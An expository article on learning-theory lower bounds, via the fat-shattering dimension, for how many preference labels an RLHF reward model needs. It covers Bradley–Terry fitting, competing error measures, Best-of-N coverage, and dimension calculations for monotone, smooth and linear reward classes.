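# Fat-shattering lower bounds on the number of preference labels a reward model needs

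## Reward models, preference labels and what a lower bound claims

A reward model is a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, which is higher for responses that people like better. AI developers fit reward models to human judgements, which are expensive, and then use the models to train language models. Learning theory, the branch of mathematics that relates the amount of data to the accuracy it allows, can give a lower bound on the number of judgements a developer needs. With fewer judgements than that, no method can guarantee an accurate reward model. One way to calculate the bound uses the fat-shattering dimension, a measure of how freely the functions in a class can vary at a given scale.

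Reward models are part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the process into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they use the reward model to score the language model's responses and adjust the language model to raise those scores. A simpler use of the reward model is to sample several responses and train on the one with the highest score. RLHF is now one part of post-training, which also includes training on tasks with checkable answers. RLHF mostly handles aspects of style and taste that nobody knows how to check with a program.

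### From a choice to a likelihood

Developers usually train reward models on preference labels. To produce a label, an annotator reads a prompt x and two responses, y and y', and picks the one they judge better. Some interfaces offer a graded scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers commonly reduce the answer to a binary choice before training. The chosen response may still be wrong, since it may only be the less wrong of the two. Lambert estimates that collecting preference labels well costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, or millions.

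Annotators disagree with one another and sometimes with themselves, so the link between reward and choice has to be a probability. The standard link is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each response a positive strength, and a response wins with probability equal to its share of the two strengths. If the strength of a response is e^r, where r is its reward, the share becomes

P(y preferred to y') = e^r(x,y) / (e^r(x,y) + e^r(x,y')) = σ(Δ),

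where Δ = r(x,y) − r(x,y') is the reward difference and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). The unit of Δ is the logit. A difference of 0 gives an even split. A difference of 1 logit gives 1/(1 + e^(−1)) ≈ 0.73, so about 73% of judgements favour y; 2 logits give 88% and 3 give 95%. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves all these probabilities alone. Comparisons therefore carry information about differences in reward and none about its overall level.

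Fitting means choosing the function r under which the observed choices were most probable. Let c be 1 if the annotator chose y and 0 if the annotator chose y'. The log-likelihood, in the form that Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, uses, is the sum over all labels of

c · log σ(Δ) + (1 − c) · log σ(−Δ).

If the model currently scores y 1 logit higher than y', a label choosing y adds log 0.73 ≈ −0.31 to the sum, and a label choosing y' adds log 0.27 ≈ −1.31. The second label lowers the sum more, and the fitting procedure changes r to increase the sum over the whole dataset. In practice, r is a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state into one number, and the procedure adjusts the weights step by step.

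When many people judge one pair, the maximum-likelihood estimate of Δ has a closed form. If 73 of 100 people choose y, the estimate is log(73/27) ≈ 0.99, very close to the 1 logit that would produce such a split on average. With ten people, the estimate is much rougher. Seven votes for y give 0.85, eight give 1.39, and with all ten the estimate is infinite.

Real datasets hold few judgements of any one pair, often only one. Fitting still works because the developer considers only the functions r in a reward class, such as all the functions that one network can compute. Within the class, the rewards of different responses are related, so a label on one pair constrains the reward difference on others. In a richer class these constraints are weaker, and the developer needs more labels. A dimension of the class is one way to measure how rich it is.

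Two problems with the Bradley–Terry assumption affect any bound that relies on it. First, if no reward function reproduces the real choice probabilities, more data will not fix the mismatch. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the fit then approaches the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true probabilities in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. Second, as Xing points out, votes may split evenly because the responses are about equally good, or because the difference is large but hard for a hurried reader to notice. The Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as a small Δ.

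The main alternative to comparisons is scalar ratings, where a person gives a single response a number, such as 1 for very poor or 5 for excellent. Developers fit a reward model to ratings by regression, with no Bradley–Terry step. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected comparisons for a dataset that already had ratings to test the two approaches on matched data, and then combined them. Unlike a comparison, a rating gives information about a response's absolute quality. However, people often find it much easier to state a preference than to give a calibrated score, and training on comparisons remains the common practice.

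Some newer reward models write a critique of the response before they score it. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) compares this design with the conventional one. If the score is a fixed function of the prompt and the response, the design affects the number of labels needed only through the set of functions the model can produce.

### Upper bounds and lower bounds

Sample complexity is the smallest number of labels with which some method reaches a given accuracy for every reward function in the class and every allowed data distribution. The accuracy is specified by a tolerance ε on the error and a small probability δ with which the method may exceed that tolerance, because any sample can be unrepresentative. A reward model's error can be defined in several ways, and the sample complexity depends on which definition is used.

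Sample complexity is seldom known exactly. Theorists trap it from two sides.

- An upper bound of N labels means: there is a method such that, for every reward function in the class and every distribution of comparisons, N labels bring the error within ε with probability at least 1 − δ.
- A lower bound of M labels means: for every method there is a reward function in the class and a distribution of comparisons such that, with fewer than M labels, the method misses ε with probability greater than δ.

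Analysing a single method is enough to prove an upper bound. Pukdee and colleagues do this for the method that maximises the Bradley–Terry likelihood over the class. Their bound on the squared error of the reward differences shrinks as the number of labels increases. It is larger when the class is richer, or when the collected comparisons poorly connect the responses the model will be tested on. An upper bound does not rule out a better method that needs fewer labels.

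A lower bound applies to every method, including those not yet invented, because the limit comes from the information in the labels. Suppose we want to determine whether the reward difference on one pair is +0.1 or −0.1 logits. Annotators choose response y 52.5% of the time in the first case and 47.5% in the second. After 400 labels, the share of votes for y still has a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, as large as its expected distance from an even split, so following the majority gives the wrong answer about one time in six. No other rule has a lower error rate when the two cases are equally likely, because the vote count contains all the information the labels provide about the difference. Halving the difference quadruples the number of labels needed. Xing gives the general result that distinguishing a difference of +a from −a takes on the order of 1/a² labels, and more if annotators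 pay little attention.

Learning a reward from any reasonably rich class involves many such questions, and when the answer to one doesn't help with the next, the label requirements add up. Results for linear rewards show this. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, consider rewards that are a weighted sum of d known features. Earlier work had found that the best achievable squared error for these rewards after n labels is of order d/n, so reaching a typical error of ε logits takes on the order of d/ε² labels. If only k of the d weights are nonzero, the best squared error falls to order k·log(d/k)/n, and Yao and colleagues prove matching upper and lower bounds of this order. With 4,000 features of which 40 matter, the label count drops by a factor of about 20, ignoring constants. A lower bound therefore applies to a particular reward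 class, and anyone who can justify assuming a smaller class can use the smaller bound for that class.

Which methods "every method" includes depends on the theorem. Some lower bounds apply only to methods whose output lies in the assumed class. The bound in *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) also covers methods that return a function outside that class. This is a stronger result, and developers should look for bounds of this kind.

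### The hardest case

The order of "for every" and "there is" in the two definitions causes most of the misreadings. In a lower bound, "for every method" comes before "there is a hard case", so the hard case may depend on the method. For example, a method that always returns a reward of zero is perfectly accurate without any labels if people are indifferent between all responses. This does not refute a lower bound of 100,000 labels, because the same method fails badly on other reward functions in the class. Refuting the bound would require a method that succeeds with fewer labels on every reward function in the class, under every allowed distribution.

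The hard instances in proofs tend to be simple. In *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (2026), where people rank whole sets of items, the hard instance has one pair of items whose values differ by exactly ε. Any method that ranks reliably needs on the order of (V/ε²)·log(1/δ) rankings on average on this instance, where V measures the noise in people's judgements.

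The hard case may also change with the number of labels. Suppose that one rare kind of prompt appears with probability p, that a model has an even chance of guessing its correct label until it has appeared once in the data, and that labels are free of noise. After n labels the expected error is p(1 − p)ⁿ/2, which is the chance of meeting the rare prompt, times the chance that it never appeared in the data, times one half for the guess. With p fixed at 0.01 and n = 1,000, this is about 2 in ten million, and it falls exponentially as n grows. But a worst-case bound uses the p that maximizes the error for each n, which is 1/(n + 1). At n = 1,000 the error is then about 2 in ten thousand, nearly a thousand times larger, and it falls only in proportion to 1/n.

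Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, describe the worst-case rate as the upper envelope of many learning curves, each of which may drop much faster than the envelope. They regard this rate as too pessimistic a guide to practice, where the data source stays the same while the developer collects more data. A stronger kind of lower bound fixes one hard distribution and holds for infinitely many sample sizes, but it is considerably harder to prove. Hanneke, Kalavasis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learning Curves of Revenue Maximization*, study the problem of setting a price from past sales and show that a seller can learn exponentially fast on each of the distributions behind the standard worst-case impossibility results.

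Bounds from the fat-shattering dimension are worst-case bounds. They limit what a developer who knows only the reward class can guarantee. A particular project may do better if its prompts are benign or the true reward is one of the simple members of the class. Pukdee and colleagues make a similar point about their own worst-case analysis, noting that some functions in the class may be hard to learn even if the actual target is not.

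### Independent draws

Nearly all of these theorems assume that the data are independent and identically distributed. "Identically distributed" means that every labelled comparison comes from the same source, with the same mix of prompts, responses and annotators. "Independent" means that, for someone who already knows how that source behaves, seeing one comparison does not help to predict the next. Some results assume less. Yao and colleagues, for instance, treat the compared pairs as fixed in advance and require only that the labels be random.

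Preference data often don't fit either half of the assumption that examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. One annotator may judge hundreds of pairs with the same preference for long answers throughout. Ranking four responses to a prompt produces six comparisons, and each response appears in three of them. Developers also tend to collect labels on responses from their latest model, so the distribution changes whenever the model does. A label count derived for independent draws therefore needs a correction before it can be compared with the size of such a dataset.

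### Why the measure should depend on scale

For yes-or-no functions, a single number, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, determines how much data a class needs. For real-valued functions, a developer needs the reward only to within a tolerance, so the measure of a class's richness should ignore finer variation. If the true difference is 1 logit and the model has 1.02, the predicted preference moves from 73.1% to 73.5%, and hardly anyone would pay for more labels to remove the error. *Scale-sensitive Dimensions, Uniform Convergence, and Learnability*, by Alon, Ben-David and colleagues, gives the example of all functions on the positive integers whose value at x lies between 0 and e^(−x). A measure that counts variation of any size is infinite for this class. But the permitted range shrinks so fast that the functions can vary freely at only two points at a scale of 0.05, and at only four at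 a scale of 0.005. The fat-shattering dimension counts such points. It is the right measure because, by a theorem of Long from 2001, which Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues (2026) extended in *Scale-Sensitive Shattering*, a method can come within about γ of the best average error in a bounded class exactly when the dimension is finite at every scale coarser than γ.

The calculation for a reward model has to start with the tolerance, which sets the scale for measuring the reward class. Because annotators compare responses rather than score them, the measurement must then move from rewards to reward differences. Both steps must come before choosing a theorem that fits the kind of label and computing a bound. The bound assumes clean, independent labels, so the next step is to correct it for noise and dependence, and the last is to compare it with the datasets developers use.

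## Deciding what "accurate" means for a reward model

The choice of error measure can change the number of preference labels a developer needs by a factor of more than a hundred. Suppose one response is truly 2 logits better than another, so that each annotator picks it with probability 0.88. Five votes are enough to identify the better response, because the majority picks the worse one only about 1.4% of the time. Estimating the size of the difference with a standard deviation of 0.1 logits takes roughly 950 votes, because the standard deviation after n votes is about 1/√(n × 0.88 × 0.12).

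### What comparisons cannot determine

Comparisons do not reveal the overall level of reward for a prompt, because adding any function b(x) of the prompt alone to every response's reward leaves the reward differences unchanged. If a reward class contains both r and r + b, no number of comparisons will guarantee a small average distance between the fitted reward r̂(x,y) and the true reward r(x,y), which is the most obvious measure of error.

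Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general test for when such an ambiguity matters. It is harmless for a given use if all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same result. This holds for choosing between responses to one prompt, since b(x) adds the same amount to every candidate's score. It does not hold for finding which of two prompts a language model answers worse, or for blocking every response that scores below a fixed threshold.

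Some methods depend on the cancellation. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) describes a way to train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The method expresses a response's reward in terms of the probability that the trained model gives it, plus a term containing a normalising sum over all possible responses. The sum takes a lot of computation to estimate, but the term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in every comparison.

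Theorists often pick one representative from the functions that fit equally well. For example, *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) requires the reward to average zero over a reference distribution of prompts and responses. This fixes one constant shared by all prompts. Fixing b(x) as well requires the average to be zero for each prompt separately.

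Scalar ratings can reveal b(x). If a person's rating equals r(x,y) plus noise that averages zero, the mean of many ratings approaches r(x,y), including b(x), the part that depends only on the prompt. But this only works if people use the scale the same way for every prompt. If they give the best available answer a 5 however poor it is, their ratings don't reveal b(x) either.

Comparisons can also determine the level of the reward if they include a common reference point. *Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Li, Ji et al., 2024) assumes that annotators can always pick a third, fixed option with a reward of zero. Without that option, annotators favour the better response 73% of the time whether the two rewards are 1 and 0 or 3 and 2. With it, they pick the third option 21% of the time in the first case and about 4% in the second, so the two levels can be told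 apart. Comparing responses to different prompts also helps, because the label then depends on b(x) − b(x'). *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) argues that nothing in the theory restricts comparisons to a single prompt. In common practice, though, annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, so the labels show only differences in reward between those responses.

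### Four measures of error

Let Δ̂ be the fitted reward difference and Δ the true one, and fix a distribution from which prompts and pairs of responses come. There are four common ways to measure the error:

- the mean absolute error in reward difference, which is the average of |Δ̂ − Δ| in logits;
- the error in preference probability, which is the average of |σ(Δ̂) − σ(Δ)|;
- the misranking rate, which is the share of pairs where Δ̂ and Δ have opposite signs;
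- the loss of true reward, which is how far the responses selected with the model fall short, on average, of the best ones available.

Adding b(x) to the fitted reward changes none of them. They can still disagree badly about the same reward model.

### From logits to probabilities

The curve σ is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1/4, so an error of ε logits changes the preference probability by at most ε/4. Likewise, an average error of ε logits changes the probability by at most ε/4 on average. The change is much smaller when one response is clearly better. The table shows the effect of an error of 0.4 logits in either direction.

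| True difference (logits) | True preference probability | Predicted, if 0.4 too low | Predicted, if 0.4 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 40.1% | 59.9% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 64.6% | 80.2% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 83.2% | 91.7% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 93.1% | 96.8% |

Near a tie the prediction is wrong by about 10 percentage points. At a difference of 3 logits it is wrong by about 2.

Converting errors in probability back to errors in logits is harder. Sun and colleagues show that the error in logits equals the error in probability divided by p(1 − p), for some p between the true and the predicted probability. Mistaking 50% for 51% is an error of 0.04 logits, whereas mistaking 98% for 99% is an error of 0.70. If no true or fitted difference exceeds 3 logits, the conversion multiplies the error by at most about 22. If the limit is 5 logits, the multiplier can reach 150.

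The same factor p(1 − p) measures how much information one label carries about the size of the difference. It is 0.25 at a tie and only 0.0066 at 5 logits, so estimating a 5-logit difference to a given precision takes nearly 40 times as many labels as estimating a difference near zero. Sriraman and Block (2026) point out in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that the sample complexity of fitting a Bradley–Terry model grows exponentially with the largest reward. Setting the tolerance in logits can therefore require a developer to collect many more labels for lopsided pairs, where the added precision hardly changes any prediction.

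An experiment in the paper on pairwise comparison data by Pukdee and colleagues shows that a reward model can estimate scores accurately and still have sizable errors in its preference probabilities. They trained a small network on simulated comparisons among 16 items, with true scores between −1 and 1. When the labels followed the Bradley–Terry model, going from 128 to 131,072 labels cut the root-mean-square error in the scores from 0.24 to 0.10, and the error in preference probability from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points. They then altered the choice probabilities so that no reward function could reproduce them, while keeping the same best-fitting scores. The error in the scores fell from 0.25 to 0.07, but the error in probability fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 points, which a developer who tracked only the scores would have missed.

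The conversions also apply to lower bounds, but in the opposite direction. Any method that gets within ε logits on average also gets within ε/4 in probability, so if getting within ε/4 in probability provably takes at least M labels, getting within ε logits does too. This is useful because much of the theory on random labels is about predicting probabilities.

### Ranking and the margin

The margin of a pair is |Δ|, the size of its true reward difference. Pukdee and colleagues note that a fitted model orders a pair correctly whenever its error on that pair is smaller than the margin. For example, if two responses are 1 logit apart, an error of 0.9 logits does not reverse them.

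To get from an average error to a misranking rate, choose any threshold k. Every misranked pair either has a margin below k or an error of at least k. If the mean absolute error is ε, at most a share ε/k of pairs can have errors that large. Therefore

misranking rate ≤ (share of pairs with margin below k) + ε/k.

With ε = 0.1 and 5% of pairs less than 1 logit apart, the misranking rate is at most 5% + 10% = 15%. Pukdee and colleagues prove a bound of the same form that uses squared error and k². To test the role of the margin, they also replaced the true scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order. This widened the smallest margins, and the network then ranked more pairs correctly from the same number of labels. The advantage shrank as the number of labels grew.

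When many responses are nearly tied, the misranking rate can stay high however accurate the rewards are. Sriraman and Block construct a case where a fixed share of responses is excellent and the rest differ in quality by tiny amounts. Each response's fitted reward is randomly a little too high or too low, by more than the gaps between the near-ties. If 10% of responses are excellent, two random responses are both near-ties 81% of the time. In half of those pairs, one reward is too high and the other too low, so the model orders the two responses at random. It therefore misranks about 20% of all pairs, and shrinking the gaps and the errors together doesn't change that figure. These mistakes do almost no harm, since the misranked responses are nearly equally good.

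The opposite failure, correct rankings with wrong probabilities, is easier to produce. Multiplying a perfect reward function by ten leaves every pair ranked correctly but turns a predicted preference of 73% into 99.995%. Whether this matters depends on how the developer uses the model. Best-of-N sampling, where a developer samples N responses and keeps the one with the highest score, depends only on the order of the scores. Sriraman and Block argue on similar grounds that ranking is the right target for a reward model, as do Sun and colleagues.

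This argument does not extend to reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original language model. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song et al., 2026) measures success by the true reward of the trained model minus β times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original. The best model for a reward r multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With β = 1 and two responses that were equally likely at first, a true reward difference of 1 logit gives a 73 to 27 split. A fitted difference of 2 logits gives 88 to 12, so the trained model changes even though the ranking stays the same. The term b(x) is still harmless, because the rescaling removes it.

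The choice of measure also affects which pairs are worth labelling. Sun and colleagues advise comparing responses that are fairly close in reward if the aim is to estimate reward differences. But they also show that annotators order more pairs correctly when rewards are more spread out. In their example with normally distributed rewards, the share of correct labels rises from 67% to 84% when the variance increases tenfold.

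### Loss of reward and coverage

Suppose that, after removing b(x), the fitted reward of every candidate response is within η logits of its true reward. If the developer picks the candidate with the highest score, that response is at most 2η worse than the best one, because the model may have scored the best response η too low and the selected one η too high. For example, with η = 0.2, a response worth 1.0 might get a score of 0.80 while one worth 0.61 gets 0.81. Selecting the second loses 0.39 logits, just under the limit of 0.40.

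This guarantee needs a limit on the largest error, which a limit on the average error does not provide. Selection makes the problem worse because it favours responses that the model overrates. To limit the average error on the selected responses using the average error on the labelled ones, we need to know how much the two distributions differ. The coverage coefficient C is the largest ratio, over all responses, of a response's probability in use to its probability in the labelled data. The average error in use is at most C times the average error on the labelled distribution.

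Best-of-N with N = 16 is a simple example. It can return a response only if that response is among the 16 draws, which is at most 16 times as likely as getting it in a single draw. So if the labelled responses come from the same language model, C is at most 16. Now suppose the fitted rewards are exact except on 1% of responses, which the reward model overrates by 5 logits. The average error is 0.05 logits per response. The chance that 16 draws include at least one overrated response is 1 − 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 15%. If 5 logits is enough to lift that response above the other candidates, the developer selects it. The average error on the selected responses is then about 0.74 logits, close to the limit of 16 × 0.05 = 0.8.

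A similar argument bounds the loss in terms of ε, the mean absolute error in reward differences when the two responses in each pair are drawn independently from the labelled distribution. If b(x) is the average of r̂ − r over the responses to each prompt, the error left after subtracting b(x) is at most ε per response on average, because averaging over the second response in a pair cannot increase the error. Both the truly best of the N candidates and the selected one have a coverage coefficient of at most N, so the average loss is at most 2Nε. To guarantee a loss of no more than 0.5 logits with N = 16, a developer would need ε ≈ 0.016. If the number of labels grows as 1/ε², as it does for linear rewards, reaching that error takes about 40 times as many labels as reaching ε = 0.1.

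The bound is often loose, but the loss does depend on coverage. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that for any method of selecting responses, there are cases where the loss is at least ¼ × √(C × mean squared error), where C is an averaged version of the density ratio and is at least 16. With a root-mean-square error of 0.1 and C = 100, the loss in those cases is at least 0.25. The paper also shows that Best-of-N can get worse as N increases, because more draws include more of the rare responses on which the reward model is wrong.

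A low misranking rate gives no such protection if rewards can be arbitrarily large. Sriraman and Block prove this with a model that gives the same top score to a small group of responses, some of which are worthless. If the group makes up 1% of responses and a tenth of it is worthless, the model misranks about 0.1% of pairs, counting a wrongly predicted tie as half a mistake. But the scores don't distinguish the worthless responses from the rest of the group, so in the worst case any selection method picks a worthless one at least 10% of the time. If the good responses are worth 50 logits, the average loss is at least 5.

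Sriraman and Block prefer to judge the selected responses by their win rate, which is how often they beat a fresh response from the original model. A low misranking rate is enough for this, because the win rate that the scores predict for Best-of-N differs from the true one by at most N times the misranking rate. If N = 16 and the model misranks 1% of pairs, the difference is at most 16 percentage points.

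### The measure for the lower bound

The lower-bound calculation uses the mean absolute error in reward difference, ε logits, over pairs from the same distribution as the labelled ones. Comparisons can determine this quantity, and ε has the same unit as the scale γ of the fat-shattering dimension. Many theorems use the root-mean-square error instead, which is never smaller than the mean absolute error, so a lower bound on the number of labels needed to reach a mean absolute error of ε also applies to reaching a root-mean-square error of ε.

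The resulting bound does not apply to ranking. A developer who only wants the right order can ignore the exact size of large differences, which may greatly reduce the number of labels needed if most margins are wide. This doesn't help if most pairs are nearly tied, because finding the order of a near-tie takes hundreds of votes. A reward model could therefore rank 90% of pairs correctly after 10,000 labels even if the lower bound for ε = 0.1 is 100,000.

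## Measuring a reward class with the fat-shattering dimension

A reward class is rich if its functions can assign many combinations of high and low values to the same responses. Three standard dimensions measure this richness. Each is the size of the largest set of responses on which every combination is possible, but each uses a different definition of "high" and "low". The same simple class can have a dimension of 1, 5 or infinity, depending on the definition.

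In that class, the reward depends only on the number of correct facts in a response. It can be any value from 0 to 1 logit, provided it never falls as the number of correct facts rises. Kearns and Schapire (1994), in *Efficient Distribution-Free Learning of Probabilistic Concepts*, motivate non-decreasing functions with the example of the word "tall". The taller a person is, the larger the share of people who agree that the word applies.

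### From VC dimension to fat-shattering

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension applies to classes of functions that output only 0 or 1. A class *shatters* a set of m inputs if, for each of the 2^m ways to label them with zeros and ones, some function in the class produces exactly those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

We can apply this to rewards by choosing one cut-off, such as 0.5 logits, and recording only whether a reward exceeds it. The example class then has a VC dimension of 1. A single response's reward can be above or below the cut-off. But if one response has fewer correct facts than another, its reward can't exceed the cut-off while the other's falls short, so one of the four patterns is missing.

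Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, define a similar quantity for rewards of 0 or 1. Their alignment dimension counts pairs of responses to the same prompt. For every way of choosing one response from each pair, some reward function must give the chosen responses 1 and the others 0. They prove that a method can learn to pick good responses from a set of candidates exactly when this dimension is finite. The dimension has no scale, so it doesn't distinguish a reward difference of 0.01 logits from one of 3.

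The pseudo-dimension extends the VC dimension to real-valued functions by giving each input its own threshold. A class pseudo-shatters m inputs if there are thresholds r₁, …, r_m such that, for every pattern of "above" and "below", some function in the class matches it. The example class has infinite pseudo-dimension. For a thousand responses with 1, 2, …, 1,000 correct facts, we can set the thresholds at 0.0005, 0.0015, and so on up to 0.9995. A non-decreasing function can pass slightly above or below each threshold in any pattern, and the same construction works for any number of responses.

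The class can still be learned. Kearns and Schapire give an efficient algorithm that learns any non-decreasing probability from random yes-or-no labels.

The fat-shattering dimension ignores variation too small to matter by requiring a gap around each threshold. Anthony and Bartlett (1999), in *Neural Network Learning*, define it as follows. A class γ-shatters the inputs x₁, …, x_m if there are thresholds r₁, …, r_m such that, for every pattern, some function f in the class has

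- f(x_i) ≥ r_i + γ wherever the pattern requires "above", and
- f(x_i) ≤ r_i − γ wherever it requires "below".

fat(γ) is the size of the largest set that the class γ-shatters.

Suppose three responses, A, B and C, contain one, two and three correct facts, respectively. For γ = 0.1 and thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the table gives a suitable reward function for each of the eight patterns.

| Pattern (A, B, C) | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C |
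|---|---|---|---|
| below, below, below | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| below, below, above | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| below, above, below | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| below, above, above | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| above, below, below | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| above, below, above | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| above, above, below | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| above, above, above | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The rewards never fall from left to right in any row, so all eight functions belong to the class and fat(0.1) is at least 3. With γ = 0.2 and the same thresholds, the pattern "above, below, below" would need a reward of at least 0.4 for A and at most 0.3 for B, which the class doesn't allow. The general calculation below shows that no other thresholds work either.

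Anthony and Bartlett prove that fat(γ) never rises as γ grows, never exceeds the pseudo-dimension, and approaches it as γ shrinks to zero. MLweb's tutorial page *Fat-shattering dimension* points out that a class with fat(γ) = 5 need not shatter every set of five inputs. One shattered set is enough for a worst-case lower bound, because the hard distribution can put all its weight on it.

### Half-width and full width

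In the definition above, γ is a half-width, so the values for "above" and "below" are at least 2γ apart. Other papers define γ as the full width. Aiyer and colleagues, for example, require values at least γ/2 above or below the threshold, so their dimension at γ = 0.2 is the half-width dimension at γ = 0.1.

The only safe way to tell whether γ is the full width or the half-width is to check the inequalities, because the name an author gives it can mislead. Anthony and Bartlett call it a "width of shattering", and MLweb writes "fat-shattered to width γ", although both use the half-width.

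At γ = 0.1, the example class has dimension 5 if γ is the half-width and 10 if it is the full width. If a developer uses 10 in a theorem stated for half-widths, and the theorem's bound is proportional to the dimension, the bound will be twice as large as it should be. Overstating a lower bound is worse than understating it, because it leads to a false claim that fewer labels can't suffice, while an understated bound is still true but weaker than necessary. The error is larger for other classes, up to a factor of 4 for linear rewards with limited weights, and it can exceed a factor of 400 for smooth functions of ten variables.

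### Non-decreasing rewards

To find the exact dimension of the example class, suppose it γ-shatters m responses, listed in order of their number of correct facts. Consider a pattern with "above" at response i and "below" at response i + 1. Some non-decreasing f must satisfy

r_i + γ ≤ f(x_i) ≤ f(x_{i+1}) ≤ r_{i+1} − γ,

so neighbouring thresholds are at least 2γ apart. The first threshold is at least γ, because "below" at the first response needs a reward of r₁ − γ, and rewards can't be negative. The last threshold is therefore at least γ + 2γ(m − 1), and "above" at the last response needs a reward of at least 2γm. Since no reward exceeds 1, m is at most 1/(2γ).

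Thresholds at γ, 3γ, 5γ and so on achieve this number. At response i, the function takes the value 2(i − 1)γ for "below" and 2iγ for "above". Even the higher of these values is no larger than the lower value at the next response, so every pattern is non-decreasing. Hence

fat(γ) = ⌊1/(2γ)⌋,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. This gives 5 at γ = 0.1, 2 at γ = 0.2 and 50 at γ = 0.01. If the rewards range from 0 to R logits, the formula becomes ⌊R/(2γ)⌋, so a range of 5 logits gives 25 at γ = 0.1.

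Allowing the reward to fall as well as rise adds little to the dimension if its total movement is limited. Anthony and Bartlett consider all functions from the interval [0,1] to itself whose rises and falls add up to at most V. The dimension of this class is 1 + ⌊V/(2γ)⌋ if γ is at most 0.5. With V = 1 and γ = 0.1, this is 6, one more than for non-decreasing functions.

### Smooth rewards

A weaker assumption is that similar responses have similar rewards. A function is L-Lipschitz if moving the input by a distance t changes the value by at most Lt. An L-Lipschitz function on [0,1] rises and falls by at most L in total, so by the result just given, the class of such functions has dimension at most 1 + ⌊L/(2γ)⌋. Points spaced 2γ/L apart, all with the same threshold, attain this bound, because the function needs to rise or fall by at most 2γ between neighbours and so is never steeper than L.

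The same idea works for inputs with d coordinates. Take two points in a γ-shattered set, with thresholds r₁ and r₂. Let f be a function that is above at the first point and below at the second, and let g be the reverse. Then

f(x₁) − f(x₂) ≥ 2γ − (r₂ − r₁) and g(x₂) − g(x₁) ≥ 2γ + (r₂ − r₁).

At least one of the right-hand sides is 2γ or more, so the two points must be at least 2γ/L apart. Conversely, the class can shatter any set of points with this spacing. The dimension is therefore the number of points that fit into the input space at that distance from one another. In the cube [0,1]^d, if distance means the largest change in any coordinate, this number is

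fat(γ) = (1 + ⌊L/(2γ)⌋)^d.

With L = 1 and γ = 0.1, the dimension is 6 for one coordinate, 36 for two and about 60 million for ten. If L is at least 2γ, the dimension is at least 2^d. For the internal features of a language model, d is in the thousands, so smoothness in every direction is too weak an assumption to make learning possible from a realistic number of labels.

For smooth rewards, the number of labels that upper bounds require also grows exponentially with the number of input coordinates, d. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) bounds the reward lost when a network learns a smooth reward function from comparisons. For Lipschitz rewards with d = 10, and no assumption that people clearly prefer the best response, the bound shrinks as N^(−1/36) in the number of labels N. Halving the bound therefore takes 2^36 (about 69 billion)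 times as many labels. A better analysis might improve the exponent, but no method can avoid exponential growth in d in the worst case.

### Linear rewards

Many reward models compute a weighted sum of features in their last step. Let the reward be w·φ, where φ is a vector of p features of the prompt and response and w is a vector of weights. If w has length at most B and φ has length at most L, then fat(γ) ≤ (BL/γ)², however many features there are. Anthony and Bartlett prove this in two steps, and MLweb's *Fat-shattering dimension for linear classifiers* also gives these steps line by line.

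First, suppose the class γ-shatters m responses with features φ₁, …, φ_m. Write s_i = +1 if the pattern requires "above" at response i and s_i = −1 if it requires "below". Some w satisfies s_i(w·φ_i − r_i) ≥ γ for every i. Adding up these inequalities gives

w·(Σ s_i φ_i) ≥ mγ + Σ s_i r_i.

If the last sum is negative, we can use the opposite pattern, which makes it positive and leaves the length of Σ s_i φ_i unchanged. Since w has length at most B, the vector Σ s_i φ_i has length at least mγ/B for every pattern.

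Second, if a coin toss for each response decides its sign, the products of different terms average to zero. The mean squared length of Σ s_i φ_i is then the sum of the squared lengths of the features, which is at most mL², so at least one sign pattern gives a length of at most L√m. Combining the two steps gives mγ/B ≤ L√m, so m ≤ (BL/γ)².

For the other direction, suppose m responses have orthogonal features, all of length L. With every threshold set to zero, choosing w = (γ/L²) Σ s_i φ_i gives response i a reward of s_i γ, as the pattern requires. The length of w is γ√m/L, which is at most B when m ≤ (BL/γ)².

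A space with p features has room for only p orthogonal vectors. More than p points would not help either, because the pseudo-dimension of weighted sums of p independent features is p. If all feature vectors of length up to L can occur, the exact value is

fat(γ) = min(p, ⌊(BL/γ)²⌋).

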